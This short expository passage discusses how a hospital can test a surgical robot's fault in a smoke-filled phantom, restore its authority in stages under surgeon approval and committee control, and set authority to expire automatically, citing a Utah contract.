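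Testing the fault directly is faster. If the robot aimed at the wrong duct because smoke had covered the lens, engineers can fill a phantom with smoke 150 times in a few days. Once the robot passes these tests, it should return at an earlier stage, with a surgeon approving each action. The committee that first gave it authority should decide when to relax that requirement. If nobody can find the cause, the hospital can restore only the actions that the fault could not have affected.

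Authority should also expire automatically. Utah's contract, for example, lapses after 12 months unless the state agrees to extend it. A hospital that sets an expiry date has to look at the records again before it renews, even if nothing has gone wrong.
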